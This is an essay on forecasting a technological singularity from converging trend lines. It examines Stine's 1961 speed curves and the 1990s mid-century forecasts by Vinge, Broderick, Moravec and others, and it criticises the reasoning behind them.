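# Predicting a Technological Transition from Trend Lines That Converge Around Mid-Century

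## What it means for trend lines to converge on a date

A trend line is a curve that a forecaster fits to past measurements of one quantity, such as computer speed or world population, and extends into the future. Writers on technology have long used trend lines to predict when inventions will arrive. Some also argue that when several lines point to the same years, something very large will happen then. The best-known forecast of this type, from the futurist writing of the 1990s, places a transition called the technological singularity near the middle of the twenty-first century. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, made the case for it at book length in *The Spike* (1997). He summarised the view of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, as one in which accelerating trends in computer science converge sometime between 2030 and 2100.

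Vinge's own claim was narrower. In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on one trend, the steady improvement of computer hardware, and guessed how far it would have to go before the event occurred. Broderick instead relies on trends converging, and his range of dates begins in 2030, when Vinge's ends.

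The technological singularity is a supposed transition after which superhuman intelligence drives events and people can no longer predict what follows. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who, in a colleague's paraphrase, spoke of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea. He credited the statistician I. J. Good with recognizing the mechanism in the 1960s. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one still, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the year 2000. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where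 a function becomes infinite or otherwise breaks down. Vinge meant a breakdown of prediction, and his argument doesn't require anything to become infinite.

### Four claims that share a phrase

People say that "the curves converge" when they mean quite different things, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

Sometimes a forecast uses only one curve, and the predicted date is when that curve crosses a threshold, the level at which the forecaster expects a new capability to arrive. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) extended past trends in computing and predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He based the threshold on a calculation that he also set out in a book (Moravec, 1998). Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina makes about a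 million such detections ten times a second, so a computer needs about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the brain. This threshold depends on the assumptions that the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, and that 1990s vision software is a fair measure of what the retina does.

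In other forecasts, two measured curves cross. In 1992 the physiologists Brian Whipp and Susan Ward drew straight lines through the men's and women's world records in running and extended both. The marathon lines met in 1998. The Roanoke Times reported in January 1992 that Whipp had told the press that "were it not for the data I wouldn't have considered it conceivable". At the end of 1998 the women's record was still more than ten minutes slower than the men's, according to The Conversation's *Will women ever be able to compete against men in Olympic events*. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, points out that women's marathon times fell quickly in the 1970s and early 1980s, when women gained more chances to compete, and that the improvement then slowed abruptly. The slowdown was already visible in 1992, since Whipp and Ward had sampled the records at ten-year intervals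 up to 1985 and the women's record set that year still stood when they published.

A crossing of two curves can be a much better forecast than that. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares the amount of text that developers use to train large language models with the stock of public text that humans have written. The largest training sets, at about 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), were growing 2.4-fold a year. The usable stock, adjusted for quality and repeated use, was around 400 trillion tokens and growing slowly if at all. At that rate, the 40-fold gap closes in a little over four years, and the paper's median date for the crossing is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Because one line is steep and the other nearly flat, an error in the estimated stock changes the date only slightly. Twice as much text would delay the crossing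 by less than a year. The forecast's main weakness is its assumption that current trends in training continue.

A stranger claim is that several curves reach infinity on the same date. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, took two thousand years of estimates of world population and economic output, together with stock market indices, and fitted formulas whose value or rate of growth becomes infinite at a finite date. They reported the same critical date for population and the economy, 2052 give or take ten years. They interpreted the infinity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, and expected the real curve to depart from the formula before reaching it. The agreement between the dates also depends on the formula. When they fitted a simpler version and left the date free, the critical dates were 2078 for population, 2068 for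 the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P index. They called the location of the critical point "still not very reliable" in fits of that sort.

Broderick relies mainly on another kind of convergence, "date convergence". Forecasters in computing, nanotechnology, genetics and other fields each estimate when some capability will arrive, and their estimates fall in the same few decades. The trend lines themselves don't converge. A curve for the number of transistors on a chip and a curve for the cost of reading a genome are in different units and share only the time axis, so where they cross on a graph depends on the scales chosen. Vinge's argument is similar but doesn't rely on date convergence. He listed several routes to superhuman intelligence (computers that "wake up", large networks, intimate links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain) and treated their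 number as a further reason for confidence, but he didn't give them separate dates. He also noted that every route except the biological one depends largely on better hardware.

Date convergence is easy to confuse with "converging technologies", a phrase that became common soon afterwards. In a 2002 US report, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge promoted merging nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science because they thought these fields increasingly shared tools and objects of study. They could be right about that even if none of the fields reaches a milestone by 2050, and two unrelated fields could reach their milestones in the same year. Links between fields can also make matching dates somewhat weaker evidence. If genetics advances because computers get faster, a forecaster who extends both trend lines and finds the same date has partly counted one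 trend twice.

### Exponential growth and the missing knee

Many of the lines in these forecasts show exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage per period. A quantity growing this way has a constant doubling time, about ten years at 7 per cent a year and about two years at 41 per cent. A quantity that starts at *x*₀ and doubles every *T* years reaches *x*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* years. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years.

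| Years elapsed | Quantity | Added in the last ten years | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 992 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 31,744 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,015,808 | 6.0 |

This series is hard to read on an ordinary graph, because if the vertical axis reaches a million, the first three decades look flat. Forecasters therefore use a semi-logarithmic graph, on which time still runs along the bottom in equal steps but each equal step up the side multiplies the quantity by ten. The height of each point is then the logarithm in the last column, which rises by 1.5 every decade, so the exponential becomes a straight line. The straight line explains much of the method's appeal, because anyone can extend it with a ruler, and some of its danger, because growth looks as modest at year 40 as it did at year 10.

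Descriptions of exponential growth often mention a "knee", the place where the curve changes from slow growth to rapid growth. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) did most to popularise the idea after Broderick, wrote that we are near the knee now. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, objected that no such place exists. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) drew the same exponential four times with different vertical scales. The knee seems to lie at time 70 in the top graph and at time 7 in the bottom one. A semi-logarithmic graph confirms his objection, because the exponential becomes a straight line, which has no bend anywhere, as Modis (2012) remarks in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*.

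The table shows the same result numerically. If the series is plotted up to year 40, with the axis just tall enough to fit it, the curve stays below a tenth of the graph's height until about year 33. If the plot stops at year 20, the curve passes that height at about year 13. Wherever the plot stops, the curve seems to take off between six and seven years before the right-hand edge. A chart that ends today will therefore always show an explosion that began a few years ago, and so would a chart drawn twenty years earlier.

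Kurzweil answers this in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He grants that the curve looks identical everywhere but argues that its consequences differ along the way. When a network grows from 10 million nodes to 20 million, and then to 40 and 80 million, he writes, the effects are far more transformative than those of the same doublings when it was small. This seems right as a description, but it defines the knee by the curve's consequences rather than its shape.

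A knee in Kurzweil's sense is the level at which a quantity begins to have large effects on society. That level cannot be read from the curve, because someone has to know what 80 million connected machines do that 10 million do not. Modis makes the same point more critically, calling a level that most observers judge to be high "clearly a source of bias". In his own example, he would date the start of the population explosion to about 1950, when there were 2.5 billion people, while some historians put it in the middle of the seventeenth century, at around 700 million. Moravec's calculation from the retina, whatever its faults, at least gives a threshold that others can check.

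Two other curves matter for dated forecasts. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, so the line bends upward even on a semi-logarithmic graph. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which an exponential never does. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

### The steps of the forecast

Anyone who argues from converging trend lines to a dated transition has to take five steps, and can go wrong at each.

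1. Choose the quantities. Even the unit matters. Whipp and Ward drew their straight lines through average running speeds, Rohrer notes, while Andrew Tatem and his colleagues, who forecast the 100-metre sprint in 2004, drew theirs through finishing times. Over a fixed distance, time is distance divided by speed, so a straight line in one unit is a curve in the other. The two teams could not both have had the right shape for the same race.

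2. Choose a curve. Past data rarely force the choice, and a poor one can look sensible for decades. Tatem's lines had women sprinters overtaking men at the Olympics of 2156. The Conversation points out that linear trends would also have women pole-vaulting close to 17 metres that year.

3. Choose a threshold, unless the forecast concerns two curves that cross or a formula that reaches infinity. Vinge describes a workshop of 1992 at which some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion.

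4. Read off the dates, with their margins of error. Tatem's team gave 2156 as the central date, but the range ran from 2064 to 2788, as Scientific American reported. Two lines that approach each other at a shallow angle will do this: a slight change of slope moves the crossing by centuries.

5. Treat the agreement of the dates as support for the transition. Ordinary extrapolation stops before this step, and the argument from convergence depends on it. Several forecasts of the same decade are stronger than one only so far as their errors are unrelated. Johansen and Sornette explain their common date by a model in which population, capital and technology drive one another. If they are right about that, the economic curve and the population curve record parts of a single process, and the second date adds much less to the first than a date from an unrelated process would.

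## An early test: the speed curve of 1953 and Stine's curves of 1961

In 1961 G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, took all five steps in a single article, "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". Nearly all the dates he gave have now passed. The anthologist Judith Merril reprinted an excerpt, *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, in which Stine starts his argument from a curve that other people had drawn.

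By his account, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speed of vehicles against time in 1953, to convince people that space flight was becoming a reality and that the Air Force should act. They predicted from the curve that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity, about 17,500 mph, late in 1957, and escape velocity, about 25,000 mph, shortly afterwards. At escape velocity a vehicle can leave the Earth for good. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik 1, on 4 October 1957. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* describes the American public's shock. A Soviet probe reached escape velocity in January 1959.

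If the story is true, this was an outstanding forecast. But the only known source for it is Stine, who told it more than three years after Sputnik. He was closely associated with William Davis, a former chief of the Air Force office, so he could well have seen the curve. He doesn't mention what other curves the office drew or how accurate they were. Merril writes in her note to the reprint that soon after Sputnik, Stine expected the first person in orbit in 1967, six years too late, so he either didn't yet know about the curve or didn't trust it.

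### Rebuilding the curve

Stine lists enough points to redraw the curve. The table uses his speeds, taking Mach 1 as 660 mph, its value at high altitude. The last column gives the average doubling time since the previous row.

| Year | Vehicle | Top speed (mph) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 BC | Person running | 10 | – |
| 2000 BC | Horse | 30 | 17,700 years |
| 1800 | Ship | 40 | 9,200 years |
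| 1905 | Train | 128 | 63 years |
| 1947 | Aircraft | 660 | 18 years |
| 1952 | Aircraft | 1,320 | 5 years |
| 1957 | Rocket, no crew | 17,500 | 16 months |

Some of these points are doubtful (no ship of 1800 sailed at 40 mph), but more accurate ones would leave the pattern much the same. The curve is steeper than an exponential, because the doubling time shrinks from thousands of years to little more than one. When Stine plotted it on a semi-logarithmic graph, the line still bent upwards. He then replaced the time axis with a reversed logarithmic scale, and the line bent upwards again. Such a scale counts time back from a chosen end date, so it builds that date into the plot.

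If the officers in 1953 had started from the aircraft of 1952 and assumed that speed would keep doubling every five years, they would have predicted orbital velocity by about 1971. Stine says science-fiction writers used an ordinary exponential and generally expected space flight around 1975. If the officers had started instead from the German V-2 rocket, which flew at about 3,500 mph during the war, they would have predicted orbital velocity by the mid-1950s with the same doubling time. The forecast for 1957 therefore depended either on a curve steeper than an exponential or on counting uncrewed rockets. Stine doesn't explain which the officers chose.

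### From orbit to infinity

Stine extended the curve for crewed vehicles and found that it became vertical by 1982, when people would travel at "near-infinite speeds". He worried that this date was too cautious. He wrote that all the other trend curves were rising too and would become vertical before 2000. By 1970 engineers might build a computer, or link several together, to match the number of circuits in the human brain, which he put at four billion. By 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun generates. Anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. He gave no date for thinking machines and only asked whether computers with as many circuits as the brain would think.

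Stine preferred the steepest curve because gentler ones had failed. He thought most laymen expect things to level off from now on. Scientists extend the present slope in a straight line, which is why in 1930 they predicted a controlled nuclear reaction no earlier than 2000, though it took only about ten years. Science-fiction writers use an exponential curve and do better, but in his view they still fall far short.

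The novelist Robert Heinlein had drawn much the same ranking in his 1952 *Galaxy* magazine article "Where To?". His graph has one rising line for human achievement up to the present and four dotted continuations. The first flattens almost at once, the second slows as returns diminish, the third is a straight line at the present slope, and the fourth, which Heinlein considered correct, keeps getting steeper. Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!* points out that the graph has no numbers, so nobody can read a date from it or prove it wrong. Stine in effect added a fifth line, steeper than an exponential, and put dates on it.

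The shape of Heinlein's curve also depends on where it starts. The blog post *We'll largely skip over the author's fixation on casual nudity* (2018) objects that 1900, where the graph begins, came at the end of a great burst of invention, and that another couple of decades of earlier data would have spoiled the shape. It is also hard to find steady acceleration from decade to decade between 1900 and the 1930s. On this view, several technologies happened to be growing steeply together in the early 1950s, and people living then naturally assumed the steep growth was permanent.

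Heinlein was much more careful than Stine about physics, though. He listed faster-than-light travel among the things people would not have by 2000, and Black Gate finds that list almost entirely right. His positive forecasts were less accurate. He was nearly right about a telephone small enough for a handbag, but wrong to predict a cure for cancer and space travel for everyone.

### Reading the curves together

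Stine's argument for combining the curves began as a complaint that other writers extended a single curve to its limit and held everything else constant. He thought scientists and managers made the same mistake. Because every trend was rising, a forecast from only one of them described a future that could not work. Stine instead asked what each advance made possible in other fields. A new metal allows a new gadget, the gadget leads to a device, and the device combines with another science to produce an instrument that a third field needs. This is sensible advice about what the previous section called converging technologies.

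Stine went further with population. On his curve, the Earth would run out of room early in the twenty-first century. Most forecasters would conclude that growth has to slow before then. Stine considered starvation, birth control and mass destruction as ways this might happen, but dismissed all three as "apparently not in the cards when other trend curves are also considered". He didn't say which curves he meant, but presumably longer lives, cheaper energy and growing knowledge would keep a crowded planet alive. He was already arguing from date convergence when he asked whether the population curve, taken with the others, pointed to "an event of major cosmic significance in the next fifty years".

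The curves Stine used to remove the limit on population were themselves extrapolated without limits. He used other trends only to remove ceilings, but if reading the curves together is a real check, it should also be able to impose them. A ceiling on energy, for example, should lower the forecast for speed.

Stine's forecasts for speed and energy show how easily two wrong forecasts can support each other. In *STINE* (1997), a passage from *The Spike* that Broderick posted to a mailing list, he considers a 100-ton ship travelling at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light, and puts its energy at more than 220 million megatons of TNT. (The standard formula gives about 150 million, which doesn't affect his point.) That is an absurd amount of fuel, unless Stine's energy forecast is also right. The Sun gives off 150 million megatons in less than two thousandths of a second, so a pilot who controlled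 the Sun's output in 1981, as forecast, would have had far more energy than he needed to reach the speed forecast for 1982.

### What happened to the forecasts

Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, the year Stine gave for the start of crewed spaceflight. Over the next eight years the top speed of a crew rose by only about 40 per cent, to roughly 24,790 mph on the return of Apollo 10 in May 1969, and it has not risen since.

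NASA's Artemis II mission, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, came close to Apollo 10's speed record. IFLScience's *Artemis II was expected to break several records* reports that the mission had looked likely to take the record, but that it was not among those listed after the flight. NASA officials gave a maximum speed of 24,664 mph, 130 mph short of Apollo 10, according to NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* (2026). The pilot, Victor Glover, told reporters that the screens on board had shown 29,839 mph, or nearly 39 times the speed of sound, and that NASA might issue a new number. NASA has described the re-entry as nearly 35 times the speed of sound. Even Glover's figure would be only a fifth faster than Apollo 10 after 57 years, whereas light is about 27,000 times as fast as Apollo 10.

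The energy forecast was even further off. Stine measured personal energy by the power of a car engine. The energy under one person's control would have had to double every three to four months to grow from 100 horsepower to the output of the Sun in the twenty years he allowed. Car engines today still produce only a few hundred horsepower.

Population growth has slowed mainly because people have fewer children, a possibility Stine ruled out. Growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Much of this was visible by the time Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, reviewed each of the forecasts in Stine's article for a futurist mailing list. He noted that population had levelled off in many countries and was shrinking in some. He thought the forecast of unlimited lifespans might prove largely accurate if nanotechnology succeeded quickly. The oldest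 people that forecast covers are now in their mid-twenties, so it hasn't strictly failed yet, but world life expectancy is still in the low seventies.

The computer forecast was the best of the extensions, although its threshold of four billion circuits was poor. Sullivan called that figure pure guesswork, and biologists now estimate that the brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. Even using Stine's figure, the date computers reached it depends on what counts as a circuit. The Cray-2 supercomputer passed four billion in 1985 if every bit of memory counts, but it took until the 2010s if only the transistors on a single processor chip count. Stine was therefore between fifteen and more than forty years early, but the growth he described did continue.

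### Why 1957 came true and 1982 did not

The Air Force officers were predicting only four years ahead, and the speed they predicted was finite and allowed by known physics. Engineers already had large rockets. Both superpowers wanted missiles that could cross continents, which have to fly at around 15,000 mph, and one of these missiles launched Sputnik. A well-informed person could have expected a satellite in the late 1950s without drawing any curve.

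The success also gave no evidence about the curve's later course. A curve that levelled off permanently at 25,000 mph could have passed 17,500 mph in 1957 just as well as one that went to infinity in 1982. Stine treated the success as support for the whole curve, but it supported only the short section that the two curves share.

In 1961 Stine also admitted that he had no idea how anyone would reach near-infinite speed. He inferred from the graph that, since the curve became vertical by 1982, a major scientific breakthrough must be coming, probably within a few years. He had noticed that each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, and that a new kind had always taken over, producing a series of S-curves, and he assumed that this pattern would continue.

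Broderick objected to this assumption, calling Stine's trends "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". Horses, trains, aircraft and rockets got faster for different reasons, so a line through their records doesn't describe a single process that has to continue. Athletes also keep breaking records, he remarks, but nobody expects a runner to cover a mile in a tenth of a second. The land speed record also combines different technologies, on a smaller scale. AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for sudden jumps in many technologies, finds that progress went from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year around when jet-propelled vehicles arrived. A forecaster who fitted one curve through that change would have mistaken the effect of jet engines for a property of land vehicles in general.

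Broderick's criticism doesn't explain why computing kept improving when vehicle speeds stopped rising. Kevin Kelly offers a partial answer on his blog The Technium, discussing a later chart of vehicle speeds by George Whitesides of Virgin Galactic. Whitesides observed that speed had reached a plateau, but that if the old tenfold gains resumed, vehicles would reach the speed of light by 2060. Kelly replies that "not every log curve continues". He argues that most long-running exponentials are in technologies based on information, while technologies based on energy, such as transport, generally don't double in the same way. This fits Stine's results, although Kelly drew the distinction after seeing which curves had stalled.

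Stine's position has serious support. In a report for the US National Academy of Sciences, the engineer F. H. Clauser (1967), quoted in *Conservatives*, wrote that comparisons of old forecasts of aircraft speed, engine power or radar range with what happened always show that engineers and scientists were too cautious. He argued that the problems they face look so formidable that they imagine a natural barrier, where progress will flatten out like a biological population that has filled its environment. Two years earlier, the biophysicist John Platt (1965) had used almost the same comparison to argue that progress would in fact level off. He wrote that technical achievement had been growing like a colony of bacteria and must likewise bend into an S-curve, and that travel and communication would level off once they had joined the world together. Platt was right about the speed of travel, since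 the record set in 1969, two years after Clauser's report, still stands.

The early forecasts of space flight, several of which are listed in Merril's note, still support Clauser's remark. Shortly after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. At the start of 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion and put the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. In January 1960 *Look* asked its experts again and printed a new timetable, with people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. Both dates were right. The experts had corrected their caution after two years of news, without needing a steeper curve. Clauser's remark is a good reason to expect engineers' forecasts to be too late, but it doesn't indicate by how much, and Stine corrected for the bias by going all the way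 to infinity.

Stine never retracted his forecasts, though he published a milder sequel in the 1980s that left out his most extravagant trends. When Broderick asked him about the original forecasts, he replied only that science fiction was still too conservative. Broderick didn't think their failure had ruled out the larger idea. In *Re: PREDICTION* (1996), his reply to Sullivan, he suggested that a plausible future might still resemble Stine's, but with perhaps another 50 or 100 years of lead time. That would move Stine's main dates from 1981–2000 to 2031–2100, almost exactly the range Broderick gave for the singularity in *The Spike*.

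## The 1990s case for a transition between 2030 and 2050

Broderick needed better trend lines than Stine's, so he replaced speed and energy with computing, brain science, molecular manufacturing and genetics. *The Spike* (1997, revised 2001) takes an epigraph from the novelist Thomas Pynchon, who wrote in 1984, half in jest, that the next great challenge would come when the curves of research in artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics converge. Broderick's conference paper "Tearing Toward the Spike" (2000) considers several possible routes and puts dates on them.

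### The argument in six steps

Set out in order, the case runs as follows.

1. Computing power per dollar has grown exponentially for decades, and will keep growing until cheap machines can do as much computing as a human brain.
2. With such machines, people will be able to make a mind at least as capable as their own, either by developing the software or by scanning a brain and copying it.
3. Molecular manufacturing and genetics are advancing quickly too. Either could speed up the work on minds, and genetics could also improve the brain directly.
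4. Once any route produces minds better than ours, the intelligence explosion that Good described will begin.
5. Forecasts for the separate routes mostly fall between about 2010 and 2050.
6. No catastrophe or ban will stop all the routes at once.

Broderick concludes in the 2000 paper that people will see a run up the curve within 10 or 20 years, and that everything will be in question by 2030, or by 2050 at the latest.

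The fourth step leaves it unclear how to combine the dates. John Clark, a participant in a mailing-list debate on the singularity, wrote that "you only need one path to go somewhere" (quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). If Clark was right, the fastest route sets the date, whether or not the others arrive in the same decade. If superhuman minds need several of these technologies together, the slowest one sets the date. Under the forecasts of the time, the transition comes before 2020 in the first case and around 2050 in the second. Broderick's range covers much of the interval between those dates without choosing between the two assumptions.

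### Computing and human-level AI

Vinge named exact years, 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. A forecaster can repeat "within thirty years" indefinitely, so Vinge gave readers a date after which they could call him wrong.

Vinge's latest date, 2030, is earlier than his own evidence suggests. Most participants at the 1992 workshop he describes accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge also expected many false starts with the software, so that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after the hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. Together, these views put the late end of the range well after 2032, but he doesn't explain why he would be surprised if nothing had happened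 by 2030. That year is his own judgement about the trend and can't be derived by extending the trend line alone.

*Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) describes a talk to computer professionals in San Diego in February 1995, in which Vinge went over the dates again. Optimists thought that machines a hundred or a thousand times better than those of 1995 could imitate a human mind, which was supposed to give a date between 2005 and 2030. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a hundredfold gain takes ten years and a thousandfold gain takes fifteen, so the hardware alone gives 2005 to 2010, and the other twenty years allow for everything else. If single neurons do much of the computing, as a minority at the workshop suspected, the brain might have a million times as much power, which adds another thirty years at the same rate.

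Vinge thought the Internet might produce the transition before anything else did. He told the San Diego audience that the number of nodes was growing by 30 per cent a month, and that even this rate could continue for a long time. It could not have, because the Internet had about five million host computers at the start of 1995, and at 30 per cent a month it would have had more nodes than the world had people by the middle of 1997.

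Daniel Clemmensen, a systems expert, gave the Internet route the earliest date of all. In his scenario, a student at two in the morning connects a decision-making program to a store of knowledge and sets it to improve itself, and by six it is running on the whole web. He expected something like this before 1 May 2006, ten years after he wrote the idea down. Hanson called it "wishful thinking", because individual computers had been joining the Internet for years without any takeoff. Clemmensen also described an exponential curve that gets steeper each time civilisation crosses a threshold such as printing, but he offered it only as an analogy and didn't base his date on any measurement.

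Two other forecasts start from the measured growth of computing power. Moravec expected cheap hardware to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s, and Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), expected a $1,000 computer to do so in about 2020. Both forecasts depend on an estimate of how much computing a brain does.

Forecasters with no attachment to the singularity also gave dates. In 1996 a team at British Telecommunications expected self-programming computers as early as 2005 and machines that emulate the human brain by about 2016. Broderick called these projections modest, "befitting a vast corporate institution", although the 2016 date is earlier than most of the enthusiasts' dates. The physicist Michio Kaku, who interviewed about 150 scientists for his book *Visions* (1997), expected computers with reasoning and common sense between 2020 and 2050. These are informed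 guesses by people who knew the field, and they may be better than an extrapolation, but nobody can check them by replotting a trend.

### Scanning a brain

Uploading means recording the structure of a particular brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy. Broderick's paper puts this in 2040 or 2050. The idea appealed to people who doubted that anyone could write the software for a mind, because copying a brain doesn't require understanding how it works. Vinge remarked in the 1998 debate that uploading avoids most people's reasons for thinking machine intelligence is impossible.

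Uploading a mind requires a scanner that can record the connections between brain cells, a computer large enough to run the result, and enough biology to know which details matter. Only computing power had a long measured record. A forecaster could extend that record to estimate when a large enough computer would exist, but had to guess when the scanner and the biology would be ready. The years 2040 and 2050 look like the estimated hardware date plus a generous allowance for the other two.

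It is also doubtful that the first upload would start the transition. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from a mind that is better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever produce a human insight. The simplest upload is a human mind run faster. Vinge thought such people "would not become much greater within themselves", although outsiders would still see a form of superhuman ability.

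### Molecular manufacturing

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines called assemblers build products by putting molecules in place one at a time. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on the same idea, extrapolated from the size of the parts in electronic devices. These had been shrinking steadily for decades and would reach the size of atoms between 2010 and 2020 if the trend continued.

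This forecast's threshold, the size of an atom, is unusually firm, but the rate at which chip features shrink is less certain. In a 2002 report, the US National Academies published figures from the chip industry's 2001 roadmap, which projected that the feature size of memory chips would fall from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 22 in 2016, halving about every six years. At that rate, features would be one nanometre across, or several atoms, in the early 2040s and would not reach the width of a single atom until the 2050s. The report also warns that transistors of the usual type cannot keep shrinking indefinitely, and that quantum effects such as charge tunnelling become important before atomic size does.

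Even if Merkle's date were right, it would apply only to chips. Manufacturers make chips by printing patterns on a surface, and a factory that printed features one atom wide would still not have a machine that picks up molecules and builds things from them. The forecast uses the projected end of chip miniaturization as the start date for this different technology.

In 1995, Drexler estimated that an assembler would arrive in about 2015. This falls in the middle of Merkle's range, but it is an expert's judgement of how long the research would take. Broderick quotes Drexler's 1988 warning that nanotechnology "will offer fertile ground for the generation of new bogosities".

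The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not cause a singularity, and Vinge agreed in his published reply. In their view, progress would level off because human designers, even with wonderful tools, would face problems too complicated for them to solve. If they were right, a date of 2015 for the first assembler is little help in predicting the date of the Spike, except that assemblers might lead to better computers.

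### Genetics and the usual timetable

James Watson and Francis Crick described the double helix of DNA in 1953, and in 2000 scientists were about to announce a draft of the whole human genome. Broderick bases his date for genetics on this single interval of about fifty years. If the next step, from reading the genome to using it for much longer lives and enhanced human beings, takes another fifty, it will be complete in about 2050. But research is speeding up, so Broderick halves the time and arrives at 2025 or 2030, which he calls "the usual timetable".

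His argument rests on two events fifty years apart, not on a trend line of regular measurements. That gap doesn't show how much harder it is to redesign a genome than to read one, so the second step could take ten years or two hundred.

The halving matters just as much. Without it Broderick would have got 2050, and dividing by three would have given him about 2017. The only reason he gives for dividing by two is the general acceleration of research. His own phrase shows that he already knew which years the other fields pointed to, and someone with 2030 in mind is likely to find halving reasonable. The genetics date therefore can't add much to the agreement.

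He could have used a measured series from genetics, the falling cost of reading DNA. But that series doesn't measure progress toward longer lives or better brains, because a laboratory that can read a genome for almost nothing still has to find out which genetic changes would produce them.

### Measurements and guesses

Extrapolating a different series can give a much later date. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) uses the growth of the world economy since 10,000 BC. It models an economy with two modes: a slow, familiar one, in which people's preference for spending now over saving limits investment, and a fast one, in which only the world's total wealth limits it. Hanson concluded that the switch to fast growth might come in roughly another century and a half, or about 2150.

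| Forecaster | What arrives | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Judgement, starting from the measured hardware trend |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap hardware equal to a brain | 2020s | Measured trend and an estimated threshold |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | $1,000 computer equal to a brain | About 2020 | Measured trend and an estimated threshold |
| British Telecommunications, 1996 | AI that emulates the brain | 2016 | Informed guess |
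| Kaku, 1997 | Computers with common sense | 2020–2050 | Informed guess, after interviews with scientists |
| Clemmensen, 1996 | Superintelligence on the Internet | Before May 2006 | Guess |
| Broderick, 2000 | Uploading | 2040 or 2050 | Guess, partly from the hardware trend |
| Merkle, 1990s | Components of atomic size | 2010–2020 | Measured trend and a physical threshold |
| Drexler, 1995 | Molecular assembler | About 2015 | Informed guess |
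| Broderick, 2000 | Longer lives and enhanced people through genetics | 2025 or 2030 | One past interval, halved |
| Hanson, 1998 | Switch to much faster economic growth | About 2150 | Model of past economic growth |

Only five of the eleven start directly from a measured series. Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil use much the same series, the growth of computing power, and each then has to estimate the computing power of the brain. Merkle uses the shrinking of components, which accounts for much of the growth in computing power. Hanson uses the only series from outside electronics, and his date is a century later than the rest.

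The table also leaves out people who saw no transition coming. In June 1996 the US Air Force, whose officers had drawn the 1953 speed curve by Stine's account, published a 3,300-page study of the world of 2025. More than two hundred people took part directly, and the Air Force consulted experts on nanotechnology, but Broderick found no truly discontinuous technologies in any of the study's six scenarios. He took this as a lack of boldness. The omission of such forecasts from the table is also a reason for caution about the agreement on mid-century, because a collection of singularity forecasts will include few forecasters who don't expect one.

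### Are the curves real?

Broderick himself raised the most basic objection when he asked whether exponential curves are "just artifacts", arbitrary lines through points that represent distinct things. Each new processor comes from a different team solving a different problem, so there is no obvious reason for the results to line up. Progress might have fluctuated wildly, or the graph might have had a sudden kink. His answer, which he called "somewhat squelching", was that the exponential is the next simplest curve to try after a straight line.

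That explains why forecasters use exponentials, but not why technology should follow one. He gave a better reason in passing when he argued that competition forces every chip company to pay for the next improvement, so someone will find it if it exists. Such competition could keep a trend steady, though, as he admitted, only while there are improvements left to find.

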